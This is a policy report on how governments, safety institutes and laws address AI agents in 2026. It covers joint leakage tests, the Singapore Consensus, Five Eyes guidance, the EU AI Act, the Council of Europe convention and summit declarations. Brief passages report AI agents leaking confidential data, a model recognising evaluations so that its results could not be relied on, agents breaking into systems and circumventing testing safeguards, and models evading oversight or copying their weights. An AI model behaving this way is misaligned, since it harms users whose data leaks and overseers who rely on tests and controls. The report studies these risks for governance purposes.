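These are average rates. In the first row, the agent would on average fail two of the four uncertain tasks, plus the two that need the calendar. With three attempts at an uncertain task, it has a one-in-eight chance of failing every time and the same chance of completing it every time.

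The same agent therefore fails from 5% to 55% of the time, and each figure could be useful for some purpose. A hacker can keep trying, so the middle row is the best guide to how dangerous an agent would be in a hacker's hands. A traveller who books three trips wants all of them to work, so the bottom row is more useful to them. Connecting the calendar lowers every figure in the table but also gives the agent more private information to leak.

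### The same office work in Singapore and South Korea

The Singaporean and South Korean institutes then ran a more realistic test together, without an attacker, to see whether agents leak information during ordinary office work. They published first results in January 2026, refined the test, and reported again in June. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes the June version, in which each institute ran three unnamed models ten times on each of 12 scenarios.

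In one scenario, an assistant agent has to arrange a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes also contain a reminder to consider suing that company, and the agent should send this reminder only to colleagues. An AI judge scored each run separately for doing the job correctly and for handling the data safely, using 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria per task.

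The two scores can differ sharply. In another scenario, a pushy customer asks about a late laptop and demands to know the supplier's prices. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models met every correctness criterion each time but also broke at least one data rule each time. A company that checked only correctness would have missed these violations.

Separate scores also prevent an agent from looking safe merely because it is weak. For example, an agent that cannot send email will not leak information that way. In January, the least capable model failed so early in South Korea's runs that 82% of the safety criteria never applied.

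Each institute designed half of the June scenarios, and both ran all of them. The table gives the share of runs that were fully correct and fully safe.

| Model | Singapore's scenarios, run by Singapore | Singapore's scenarios, run by South Korea | South Korea's scenarios, run by Singapore | South Korea's scenarios, run by South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17% | 15% | 21% | 20% |
| B | 58% | 35% | 36% | 32% |
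| C | 23% | 27% | 19% | 18% |

The institutes built their tools and simulated users separately to see whether this would change the findings. Most of their results are within five percentage points of each other. The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios, where the gap is 23 points. Nearly all of Model B's runs on those scenarios were fully safe at both institutes, so the gap comes from correctness. In Singapore, 35 of 60 runs were fully correct, compared with 21 of 60 in South Korea.

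### How far the results can be trusted

By this measure, both institutes ranked the three models in the same order on each set of scenarios, even where their percentages differed. The ranking is therefore more reliable than any single percentage. The leaks are also a solid finding, because they appeared in two environments that separate teams built. The common evaluation framework promised in Paris would need to standardise tools, limits and scoring as well as tasks if governments want to compare percentages.

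But a joint test of this size can't certify that an agent is safe. If an agent leaks data once in every 50 runs, the chance that ten runs will all be clean is about 82%. The testers would probably miss a problem that a travel company with thousands of customers would run into on the first day.

The institutes also withheld the models' names, so a guesthouse owner choosing a booking agent cannot use the scores. Even if the names were public, the scores would apply to models running in the institutes' own scaffold, and a commercial product may have stronger or weaker safeguards. The tests did not put agents from different companies together, so they could not reveal problems that arise only when such agents interact.

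### The 2026 Singapore Consensus

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (lead writers Casper, Mindermann and Galeev, 2026) sets out what it would take to close some of these gaps. It followed a meeting in Singapore in May and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and officials from several governments. All of them took part as individuals, so the text doesn't commit their employers. It is described in the text as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document".

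Its priorities for agents in the economy include:

- tests that better predict how reliable an agent will be in real use
- controlled environments in which an agent's mistakes stay contained
- defences against prompt injection
- ways to monitor an agent while it runs and to intervene
- adversarial tests of several agents working together
- systems for identifying agents, so that people can trace their actions

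The contributors also want tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. They cite a case in which the evaluation company Apollo Research found so much of this awareness in a Claude model that it could not rely on its results as evidence of the model's alignment. Another priority is secure facilities for outside evaluators. Ideally, the evaluator could not copy the model and the developer could not see the test questions, which would remove a common reason for refusing access.

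A companion report on managing the risks of agents sets out ten principles, including traceable identity, interruptibility and human oversight. The report describes the evidence for these principles as uneven, and weakest for systems of several agents.

They also point out that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. That limits what a research agenda can achieve, since better tests would not have helped the guesthouse owners in Lisbon if the travel company had no reason to run them.

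### Security advice from five countries

Companies are deploying agents before this research is finished, and cybersecurity agencies have started to advise them. On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) released guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. According to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), this was the alliance's first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agentic AI.

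AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* quotes the agencies' advice that, until security practices and testing methods mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. The agencies also advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, according to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026). This follows the security principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires.

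Summaries of the guidance differ on whether companies may eventually use agents for riskier tasks. PAI Platform reports that organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* describes a gradual rollout that starts with lower-risk tasks, which would let a company move on to riskier ones as it gains experience. The second reading fits better with the advice to be careful until methods mature, which implies that the limits can loosen later.

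For the guesthouse in Lisbon, least privilege would mean that its booking agent can see which rooms are free and enter reservations, but cannot open the owners' bank account or the folder of passport scans. Reversibility takes more work, because the owners would need a log of every price the agent quotes and every booking it changes to know what to undo. As in Singapore's framework, a person should approve actions that are hard to undo, such as cancelling a confirmed guest in August. All this takes time for a small business, and the owners may reasonably decide that such a restricted agent isn't worth having yet.

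These precautions also help when no attacker is involved. An agent that never receives the supplier's prices cannot reveal them to a pushy customer. Such leaks concern data protection authorities as much as cybersecurity agencies, because many privacy laws require organisations to use no more personal data than a task needs.

The guidance advises organisations but commits the agencies themselves to nothing, so it does not count as a multilateral commitment. It has no deadline, and no one checks whether companies follow it. Unlike the Call for Control and the Paris Declaration, it names agents explicitly and sets out what companies should do. Two US agencies support it, although the US government did not sign the Paris Declaration, so governments that disagree about AI safety declarations can apparently still agree on how to protect a computer network.

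## Binding law that covers agents: the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will legally require companies to take some of the precautions that the cybersecurity agencies only recommend, such as human oversight and logs. The Council of Europe's convention on AI would also create legal duties, but for states. Both texts define AI systems broadly enough to cover agents, though neither singles them out.

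### A recruitment agent under the AI Act

Suppose a software company in Rotterdam builds a recruitment agent on an American developer's general-purpose model and sells it to a hotel group in Lisbon. The agent reads 200 applications for a receptionist's job, ranks them, emails the top ten and books their interviews. Under the Act, the American developer is the provider of the model, the Rotterdam company is the provider of the AI system, and the hotel group, which uses the system, is the deployer.

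The Act has no separate category for agents, but according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are "sufficient to cover AI agents". An agent typically combines a general-purpose model with an interface, which makes it an AI system, so the rules for both models and systems are relevant. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in April that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*).

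The Rotterdam company should then check the Act's list of prohibited practices, because a prohibited agent needs no further classification. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* advises this check. If the agent judged applicants' emotions from video interviews, for example, the company probably could not sell it for that purpose.

The next step is to decide whether the use is high-risk. An annex to the Act lists high-risk uses, including filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. An exception covers systems that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, so an agent that only booked interviews might not be high-risk. But the exception never applies to a system that profiles people, and ranking applicants by their personal histories is profiling, so this agent is high-risk. A provider that relies on the exception must still document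 its reasoning and register the system. The Commission has published draft guidelines on classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

### What each company must do

The model's developer must give the Rotterdam company enough technical information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also keep documentation for regulators, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than a certain amount of computation, but the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The Commission notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, so a developer could face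 stricter duties because its model works well as an agent.

Most of the duties for the recruitment agent fall on the Rotterdam company. It must manage risks throughout the agent's life, check the quality of any training data it uses, write technical documentation and make the agent accurate and secure. Before selling the agent, the company must also show that it meets these requirements. For recruitment, the company does this assessment itself, so the Act does not guarantee the independent evaluation that the leaders asked for in the Call for Control.

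Three of the Act's requirements matter especially for agents:

- Human oversight. The company must design the agent so that a person can understand its limits, reject or reverse its output, and stop it with a button or similar procedure. The hotel group must give this job to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act does not require them to approve every rejection, so a recruiter who reviewed only the ten best applicants might never notice a mistake among the other 190.
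- Logging. The agent must automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation. Both companies must keep the logs they control for at least six months. An applicant who waited eight months to complain might find that the logs no longer existed.
- Serious incidents. These include deaths, serious damage to property, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If the agent began rejecting women because of their sex, the Rotterdam company would have to tell the national authority no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

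The hotel group must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the agent, and tell applicants and workers' representatives that it is in use. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a large company, the limit is the higher of the two.

A national authority would supervise the Rotterdam company. If the American developer itself sold the recruitment agent, the Commission's AI Office would normally supervise both the model and the agent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, extends this arrangement to cases where the model and the system come from different companies in the same corporate group. It makes some exceptions, for instance where a specialised regulator already supervises the sector.

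The amendments also weakened a duty that covers all providers and deployers. The Act used to require them to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to "take measures to support" the development of that knowledge, but need not guarantee any particular level.

### The dates now in force

The high-risk rules for recruitment start in December 2027. Guides written before July 2026 give the original date of August 2026, which the amendments postponed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates below come from the amending regulation, Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

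| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original list of prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and fines for model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August, and new bans on AI-generated intimate images |
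| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules |

The incident duty is not in the postponed part of the Act. But it applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect on recruitment agents until the classification rules start in December 2027.

Some agents will be exempt from the high-risk rules for longer. If the Rotterdam company lawfully sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. It is unclear whether replacing the underlying language model would count as a significant change, though it could change almost everything about an agent. The company would also have a reason to postpone useful safety improvements if they might trigger the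 full rules.

Until then, the EU's data protection law gives applicants some protection. It generally prohibits important decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions that usually come with a right to human review. Applicants whom the agent rejected without any real human involvement could invoke this law.

The transparency duty already applies too. The European Commission (2026) issued guidelines on it on 20 July that specifically address agents, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*. If an agent emails applicants, its provider must design it to inform them that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty could also help the guesthouse owners in Lisbon if the traveller's agent wrote to them directly, but not if it exchanged messages only with their booking agent, because there would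 be no person to inform.

The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. The AI Office is monitoring the technology, and a recent tender for technical help includes a contract on evaluating agents' safety and security.

### Loss of control in the code of practice

The Act describes the duties of model providers in general terms. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how providers can fulfil them. The code's safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk and deals with loss of control in much more detail than the Paris Declaration does.

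Signatories must assess every such model for four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For loss of control, the developer considers capabilities such as working autonomously, planning over long periods and evading oversight, as well as what tools the model will have and how closely people will supervise it. Tests should reflect how people will use the model, so if customers will run it as an agent, the developer should test it as an agent rather than as a bare chatbot.

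The developer then compares the results with limits it set in advance. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it must reduce the risk or not go ahead with the model. The code suggests safeguards such as identifying models and monitoring incidents among interacting agents, which are similar to the ITU's work on agent identity. Signatories must also report serious incidents. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights to an outside system. The Paris Declaration is less detailed and sets no such deadline.

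The code's main weakness is that each company sets its own limits, including limits on autonomy, so two developers could get the same test result and reach opposite decisions. The AI Office can challenge a company's reasoning, which makes the code stronger than a purely private policy.

The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to the code of practice included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No leading Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that did not sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance in some other way. According to the European Union's amending regulation, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and following one does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Providers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as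 adequate, so signing gives them a recognised way to argue that they comply.

### What the Council of Europe convention requires of states

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs that may influence "physical or virtual environments". An agent that rejects a job applicant or books a room fits this definition. The convention applies where AI could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so discrimination by a recruitment agent is a much clearer case than a late cancellation by a booking agent.

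Each state that becomes a party must have measures for transparency, oversight, accountability, privacy and equal treatment. It must also manage risks, which includes requiring tests before first use "where appropriate", and consider whether to ban some uses. It must ensure that people whose human rights an AI system has violated have an effective remedy, that those affected can complain to an authority, and that they get enough information to contest a decision that relied substantially on the system.

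The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), a commentary that accompanies the convention, contains the wording closest to a shutdown requirement. It suggests that when an AI system makes or substantially informs decisions affecting human rights, human oversight should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has built-in limits it cannot override and that it responds to its human operator. This would be a sensible requirement for a recruitment agent, but the treaty's own articles do not include it.

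The convention treats public bodies more strictly than companies. If a city council used the recruitment agent, the state would have to apply the convention to it. For a private hotel group, the state must "address risks and impacts" but can choose how, and has to declare its choice. The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, on Overheid.nl, contains three such declarations. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies. The EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine promises unspecified "other appropriate measures". The Council of Europe's commentary allows voluntary measures for companies, so a government could rely on an industry code if the code adequately addressed the risks.

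There are three main exceptions:

- States do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, though other international law still applies.
- National defence is outside the convention entirely.
- Research on systems not yet available for use is also outside, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The convention's research exception matters for agents because some have broken into real systems during tests. If an agent took personal data in such a test, the exception might not apply. An agent that misbehaved only inside a closed laboratory would probably fall outside the convention, although the Paris shutdown pledge covers internal use.

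### Why the convention does not bind anyone yet

The convention had 21 signatories by 23 October 2026, according to Overheid.nl. Fifteen are members of the Council of Europe:

- Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Georgia
- Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, and North Macedonia
- Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, and the United Kingdom

The other six are Canada, the EU, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026.

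The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. Four more signatories must therefore ratify, including at least three member states. A waiting period of at least three months follows, so even if all four ratified in December 2026, the convention would not enter into force until 1 April 2027.

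Indonesia and China took no part in the drafting and cannot join yet. Once the convention is in force, the Council of Europe can invite such countries, but only if all existing parties agree.

The parties would then check compliance mainly through reports and discussion. Each state must report on its measures within two years of joining and periodically afterward. A Conference of the Parties, made up of the states' representatives, can discuss problems and make non-binding recommendations, but it has no fixed schedule. Each state must give at least one independent body the powers and resources to oversee compliance at home. The Council of Europe's commentary allows this body to be part of the government if it is sufficiently independent in its work. States must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and the convention creates no court or fines.

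### One article of each under the six questions

The table compares the AI Act's rule on serious incidents with the convention's article on oversight.

| Question | AI Act, Article 73: serious incidents | Convention, Article 8: transparency and oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Each state that is a party |
| How strong is the verb? | "Shall", in binding law | "Shall", in a treaty not yet in force |
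| What must they do? | Report serious incidents to the national authority | Have measures ensuring "adequate" transparency and oversight requirements |
| To which systems? | High-risk AI systems, including agents with a listed use | AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| By when? | Normally within 15 days, with shorter limits for some incidents | No separate deadline for the measures |
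| Who checks? | National authorities or the AI Office | A national oversight body, and the Conference of the Parties through reports |

The AI Act's article is close to the invented 72-hour reporting clause used earlier. Its normal deadline is longer, but it defines a serious incident and gives authorities powers to investigate. The convention's article leaves each government to decide what is "adequate", so two states could both comply while applying very different rules to the same recruitment agent.

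### Whether these laws leave gaps for agents

Critics can first object that it is unclear who the provider is. Suppose the hotel group had bought a general office agent to answer email, and a manager then told it to rank job applicants. The hotel group would become the provider of a high-risk system because it changed the agent's purpose, and it would take on duties it could hardly fulfil alone. The 2026 amendments require the original provider to help by sharing documentation, disclosing known failures and giving technical access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, as many sellers will probably do in their terms.

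Chains of agents also make the Act's supplier rules hard to follow. The Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools and components, setting out the information and help they must give. But the recruitment agent might choose another company's agent from an online directory to check references, and the Rotterdam company cannot negotiate an agreement with a supplier that its agent finds mid-task. It could limit the agent to approved suppliers, which would be safer but would give up much of the benefit of open agent networks. The requirement also exempts free and open-source tools offered to the public, unless they are general-purpose models, so an add-on from a public registry may come with no agreement.

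Customers can also add tools after the sale. If the hotel group lets the agent search applicants' social media, the original safety assessment may no longer describe the product. A substantial change that the provider did not plan for can require a new assessment and make the hotel group the provider. This gives the Rotterdam company a reason to describe possible future tools as broadly as possible, although a broad description gives little help in assessing the risks.

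Ruan considers frameworks such as the AI Act broadly adequate for agents that one company designs and runs, but insufficient for open networks, where agents with different owners find one another and nobody coordinates them. Even if such a network followed the AI Act, the convention and three other frameworks, it would still lack institutions to connect the five sets of rules.

The reply is that the law regulates companies and uses, so it does not need a special rule for each technical design. The hotel group is still using AI to recruit, however many agents help to rank the applicants, and the Rotterdam company is still responsible for the product it sold. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) also maps the duties that agent providers have under other EU laws, such as those on data protection, cybersecurity, digital services and product liability. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial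 Intelligence*, a legal analysis named after the convention, argues that the convention's principles can help shape how human rights standards develop. This could give the convention some influence beyond the duties it places on states.

This reply is convincing for the recruitment agent, because a rejected applicant knows which employer to complain to and that employer is in the EU. The delay until December 2027 is a bigger problem for the applicant than the Act's lack of a definition of agents. The reply is weaker for chains of agents, because a general duty to manage risk does not help much if nobody can tell which agent made the mistake.

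The gap is larger for the guesthouse owners in Lisbon. The Act does not list booking rooms as a high-risk use, so its rules on oversight, logs and serious incidents would not apply to the travel company. The convention places duties on states, so the owners could not use it to claim money from a company. The EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software sold after 9 December 2026, entitle people to compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for income lost on an empty room. The owners would have to rely mainly on national contract law.

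## Comparison with the AI summit declarations, 2023 to 2026

Before most of the texts on agents appeared, governments had adopted joint texts on AI at four summits, held in Bletchley Park, England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). All are soft law. The texts from the first two summits mainly address dangers from advanced models, including loss of control, while the later ones mostly cover access to AI and its benefits. Only one of the texts, from Seoul, mentions agents, in a single sentence about "agentic capabilities".

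### Bletchley and Seoul

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, identify two main sources of danger in frontier AI: intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second means that a system might act against people's wishes without anyone misusing it. They "resolve" to cooperate to identify and understand such risks and "as appropriate act", so each government can decide whether to act at all. They assign developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encourage them to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

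Six months later, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. In the declaration's annex, the leaders expressed a "shared ambition" to build an international network for the science of AI safety. That network started in November of that year and now tests agents. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains the declaration, its annex and the ministers' statement.

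The ministers came closest to addressing agents. They recognised that severe risks could arise if a model evaded human oversight, for instance by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. They said it was important to gather more data on models or systems with "highly advanced agentic capabilities" and necessary to prevent their misuse or misalignment. They suggested that developers could build in "the capacity for meaningful human oversight". In September 2026, the leaders who signed the Call for Control reported that AI systems had circumvented testing safeguards, a problem the ministers had identified more than two years earlier.

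The ministers had promised little about safeguards, however. The British government's closing summary, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), reported that countries had "committed to working with companies to implement appropriate safeguards", but in the statement itself the ministers only "acknowledge the necessity" of doing so. They did plan to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which risks would become severe, with the "ambition" of having proposals ready before the next summit.

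Companies went further in Seoul, where sixteen of them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. In later commentary on the pledges, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute counted 20 companies, including NVIDIA. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy texts, reproduces the commitments in full.

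Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. The framework had to do three main jobs:

- Set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be "intolerable", and explain them with specific examples.
- Describe how the company would keep risks below those thresholds, for instance by changing a model's behaviour or protecting its weights from theft.
- Set out what the company would do if a model reached a threshold. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

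The last point is a promise not to go ahead, which is rare in these texts, but it is easy to weaken because each company sets its own thresholds. A company that set a very high threshold for autonomy could release almost any agent without breaking the promise. The companies agreed to take advice on thresholds, including from their home governments "as appropriate". The commitments also allow them to withhold details if releasing them would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information.

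### Paris and New Delhi

The Paris summit statement of February 2025 has no thresholds. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. Higher totals, such as the more than 60 countries mentioned earlier, probably come from later lists or include the two organisations. China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

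The signatories' priorities included access to AI in poorer countries, jobs, energy use and avoiding market concentration. They launched a platform to support AI in the public interest and reaffirmed a commitment to start the UN's Global Dialogue and scientific panel, both of which have since begun work. On safety, they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They also promised to keep addressing AI's risks to the integrity of information, which would cover a flood of false news articles but not an agent that ignored an order to stop. The statement does not mention agents, autonomy or control of AI systems.

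New Delhi hosted the fourth summit, the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The summit's declaration has sections on sharing AI resources, economic growth, security, science, social access, skills and energy. In most of them, the endorsers "take note of" or "recognize" an initiative and describe it as voluntary. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, and "safety" and "risk" do not appear.

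The declaration's section most relevant to agents is "Secure and Trusted AI". In it, the endorsers recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", and suitable technical solutions and policies. They also recognise the development of a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices. A travel company could use such a collection to test its booking agent for prompt injection, but the declaration does not require this and has no provisions specific to agents.

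The number of endorsers grew after the summit. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations on 21 February. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* counts 91 countries and organisations. About 118 countries took part in the summit, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), so roughly 30 attended without endorsing the text.

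Companies also made pledges in New Delhi. These are separate from the declaration, which only countries and international organisations endorsed.

### The texts side by side

The table lists the summit texts and the main 2026 texts on agents and frontier models in date order. It also includes the APEC and ASEAN–Japan texts because they show how those governments write about AI more generally.

| Text | Date | Signatories | US / China signed? | Agents named? | Strongest verb on safety or agents | Deadline | Who checks? |
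|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Nov 2023 | 28 countries, EU | Yes / Yes | No | "Resolve" | None | Nobody |
| Seoul Declaration and annex | May 2024 | 10 countries, EU | Yes / No | No | "Intend to" | None | Nobody |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | 27 countries, EU | Yes / No | Yes | "Resolve" | Feb 2025, as an "ambition" | Nobody |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | For companies only | No | "Commit not to" | Feb 2025 | Nobody appointed |
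| Paris summit statement | Feb 2025 | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | No / Yes | No | "Will keep addressing" | None | Nobody |
| ASEAN–Japan statement | Jan 2026 | ASEAN's digital ministers, Japan | No / No | No | "Commit to" | None | Nobody |
| New Delhi Declaration | Feb 2026 | 87 countries, EU, one UN agency | Yes / Yes | No | "Recognize" | None | Nobody |
| Five Eyes guidance | May 2026 | Agencies from 5 countries | Yes / No | Yes | Advice only | None | Nobody |
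| Hiroshima reporting framework 2.0 | May 2026 | Over 50 organisations pledged to use it | For organisations only | Yes | "Must", for those that file | Every 12 months | OECD, for completeness |
| ITU focus group's terms | July 2026 | None needed | No signatures | Yes | Tasks for the group only | None for the final report | Study Group 17 receives the reports |
| China's initiative on agents | July 2026 | None known besides China | No / Proposed it | Yes | "Call on" | None | Nobody |
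| Call for Control | Sept 2026 | 20 countries, European Commission | No / No | No | "Call for" | None | Nobody |
| Paris Declaration | Nov 2026 | 9 governments, 9 companies | No / No | No | "Commit" | None | National authorities and independent evaluators, for safety standards only |
| APEC Shenzhen Outlook | Nov 2026 | 21 economies | Yes / Yes | No | "Will support" | None | Nobody |

Several entries depend on how strictly one reads the texts, so these are the rules behind each column:

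- Signatories. The numbers come from a published list where there is one, with countries and organisations counted separately. For Bletchley, the list is of countries "represented" at the summit, and the table leaves out New Zealand, which joined in October 2024. The Call for Control had 21 countries a day after its launch.
- The United States and China. Attendance does not count. China sent officials, academics and companies to Seoul and joined the discussions on safety, but it is not among the countries that signed.
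- Agents. A text gets a "yes" only if it uses "agent" or "agentic" for AI. The Paris Declaration's "growing autonomy" and Bletchley's "issues of control" do not qualify, though both are relevant to agents.
- Strongest verb. The verb must describe what the signatories will do about the safety, security or control of AI, or about agents. In the Call for Control, the leaders write that "we must address these risks and strengthen oversight", but this states a general need and not what they will do. The table therefore gives "call for", the verb that introduces their specific requests. The rule also excludes the phrase "committed to" in the Seoul ministers' statement, which they use for promoting innovation and AI education. They "resolve" to support further reports on AI risk.
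- Deadline. A date for the next summit is not a deadline, since a government can attend a meeting without having done anything. The Seoul ministers at least set a target for their work on thresholds, so the table includes it.
- Who checks. The text has to give somebody other than the signatory a role. The Paris Declaration gives one to national authorities and independent evaluators, but only for compliance with safety standards. Outside researchers scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), but no text from Seoul had asked them to.

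The Bletchley Declaration, the New Delhi Declaration and the APEC Outlook are the only texts that both the United States and China signed, and none of them mentions agents. Both countries belong to the ITU, but its focus group's terms are working instructions that no government signs.

### Models and access, then identity and delegation

At the Bletchley and Seoul summits, governments asked what a very capable model might do and whether people could still control it. In Paris and New Delhi, they mostly asked who would be able to use AI and benefit from it. The agent texts from the ITU's group and China's initiative are based on the assumption that agents will act for people and deal with one another, so they cover how to identify an agent or make it work with others.

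The texts differ in what they mean by "interoperability". In the Seoul Declaration, leaders recognise the importance of interoperability "between AI governance frameworks", the same regulatory sense as in the ASEAN–Japan statement. The ministers use the word for cooperation between safety institutes, and the Chinese text uses it for agents. A search for the word alone would wrongly suggest that governments had been working on agent protocols since 2024.

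The Bletchley and Seoul declarations did not address losses as small as the one in the Lisbon example, where the agent that reserved three guesthouses had not escaped anyone's control. Verifiable identity and a record of delegation would help the guesthouse owners find out who was behind the traveller's agent. The access promised in Paris and New Delhi would not, though it might help them afford a booking agent of their own.

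The older texts are still useful for agents in one respect. The Seoul ministers' statement lists factors for judging a frontier model's risk, including the "broader system into which an AI model may be integrated". An evaluator following this list would test the travel app's agent with the card and calendar connected, as well as the model behind it.

Control returned as a subject in autumn 2026, with the Call for Control and the Paris Declaration, though among a smaller group of governments. The Government.nl version of the declaration lists earlier work it builds on, including the commitments companies made in Seoul and the Hiroshima process, but does not mention Bletchley, New Delhi or the summit France hosted in 2025. Only six of the nine governments that signed the declaration had also signed the statement from the 2025 summit. The United Kingdom, one of the other three, had refused to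 sign it.

### Which texts companies sign

Companies joined three of the texts in the table: the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the Paris Declaration and, by pledging to file reports, the Hiroshima framework. All three call for actions within the companies' power, and they use some of the firmest verbs in the table. Of the texts adopted by governments alone, only the ASEAN–Japan statement uses "commit to".

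This makes sense because a company can promise to publish a safety framework without passing a law, while a prime minister who promises mandatory testing may need a vote in parliament. But the pattern also reflects who could sign. The Call for Control asks more of companies than most of the texts, including mandatory testing before release, and no company has signed it. According to the President of Finland, it remains open to "leaders of other countries", so companies were not invited. China's initiative also addresses companies but names no company supporters.

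Companies do not sign every text open to them either. Five of the nine companies that signed the Paris Declaration had also made the Seoul commitments: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Eleven of the first 16 Seoul signatories did not sign the Paris Declaration, including Amazon, Google, Meta, xAI and Zhipu.

One possible reason is that governments have different roles under the two texts. In Seoul, each company wrote its own framework and chose its own thresholds. In Paris, the signatories promised strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. That could explain Meta's absence, since Meta also refused to sign the EU's code of practice for model providers. It does not explain Google's absence well, because Google signed the code even though the European Commission supervises it. Google may have had undisclosed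 objections to the Paris wording or the political setting.

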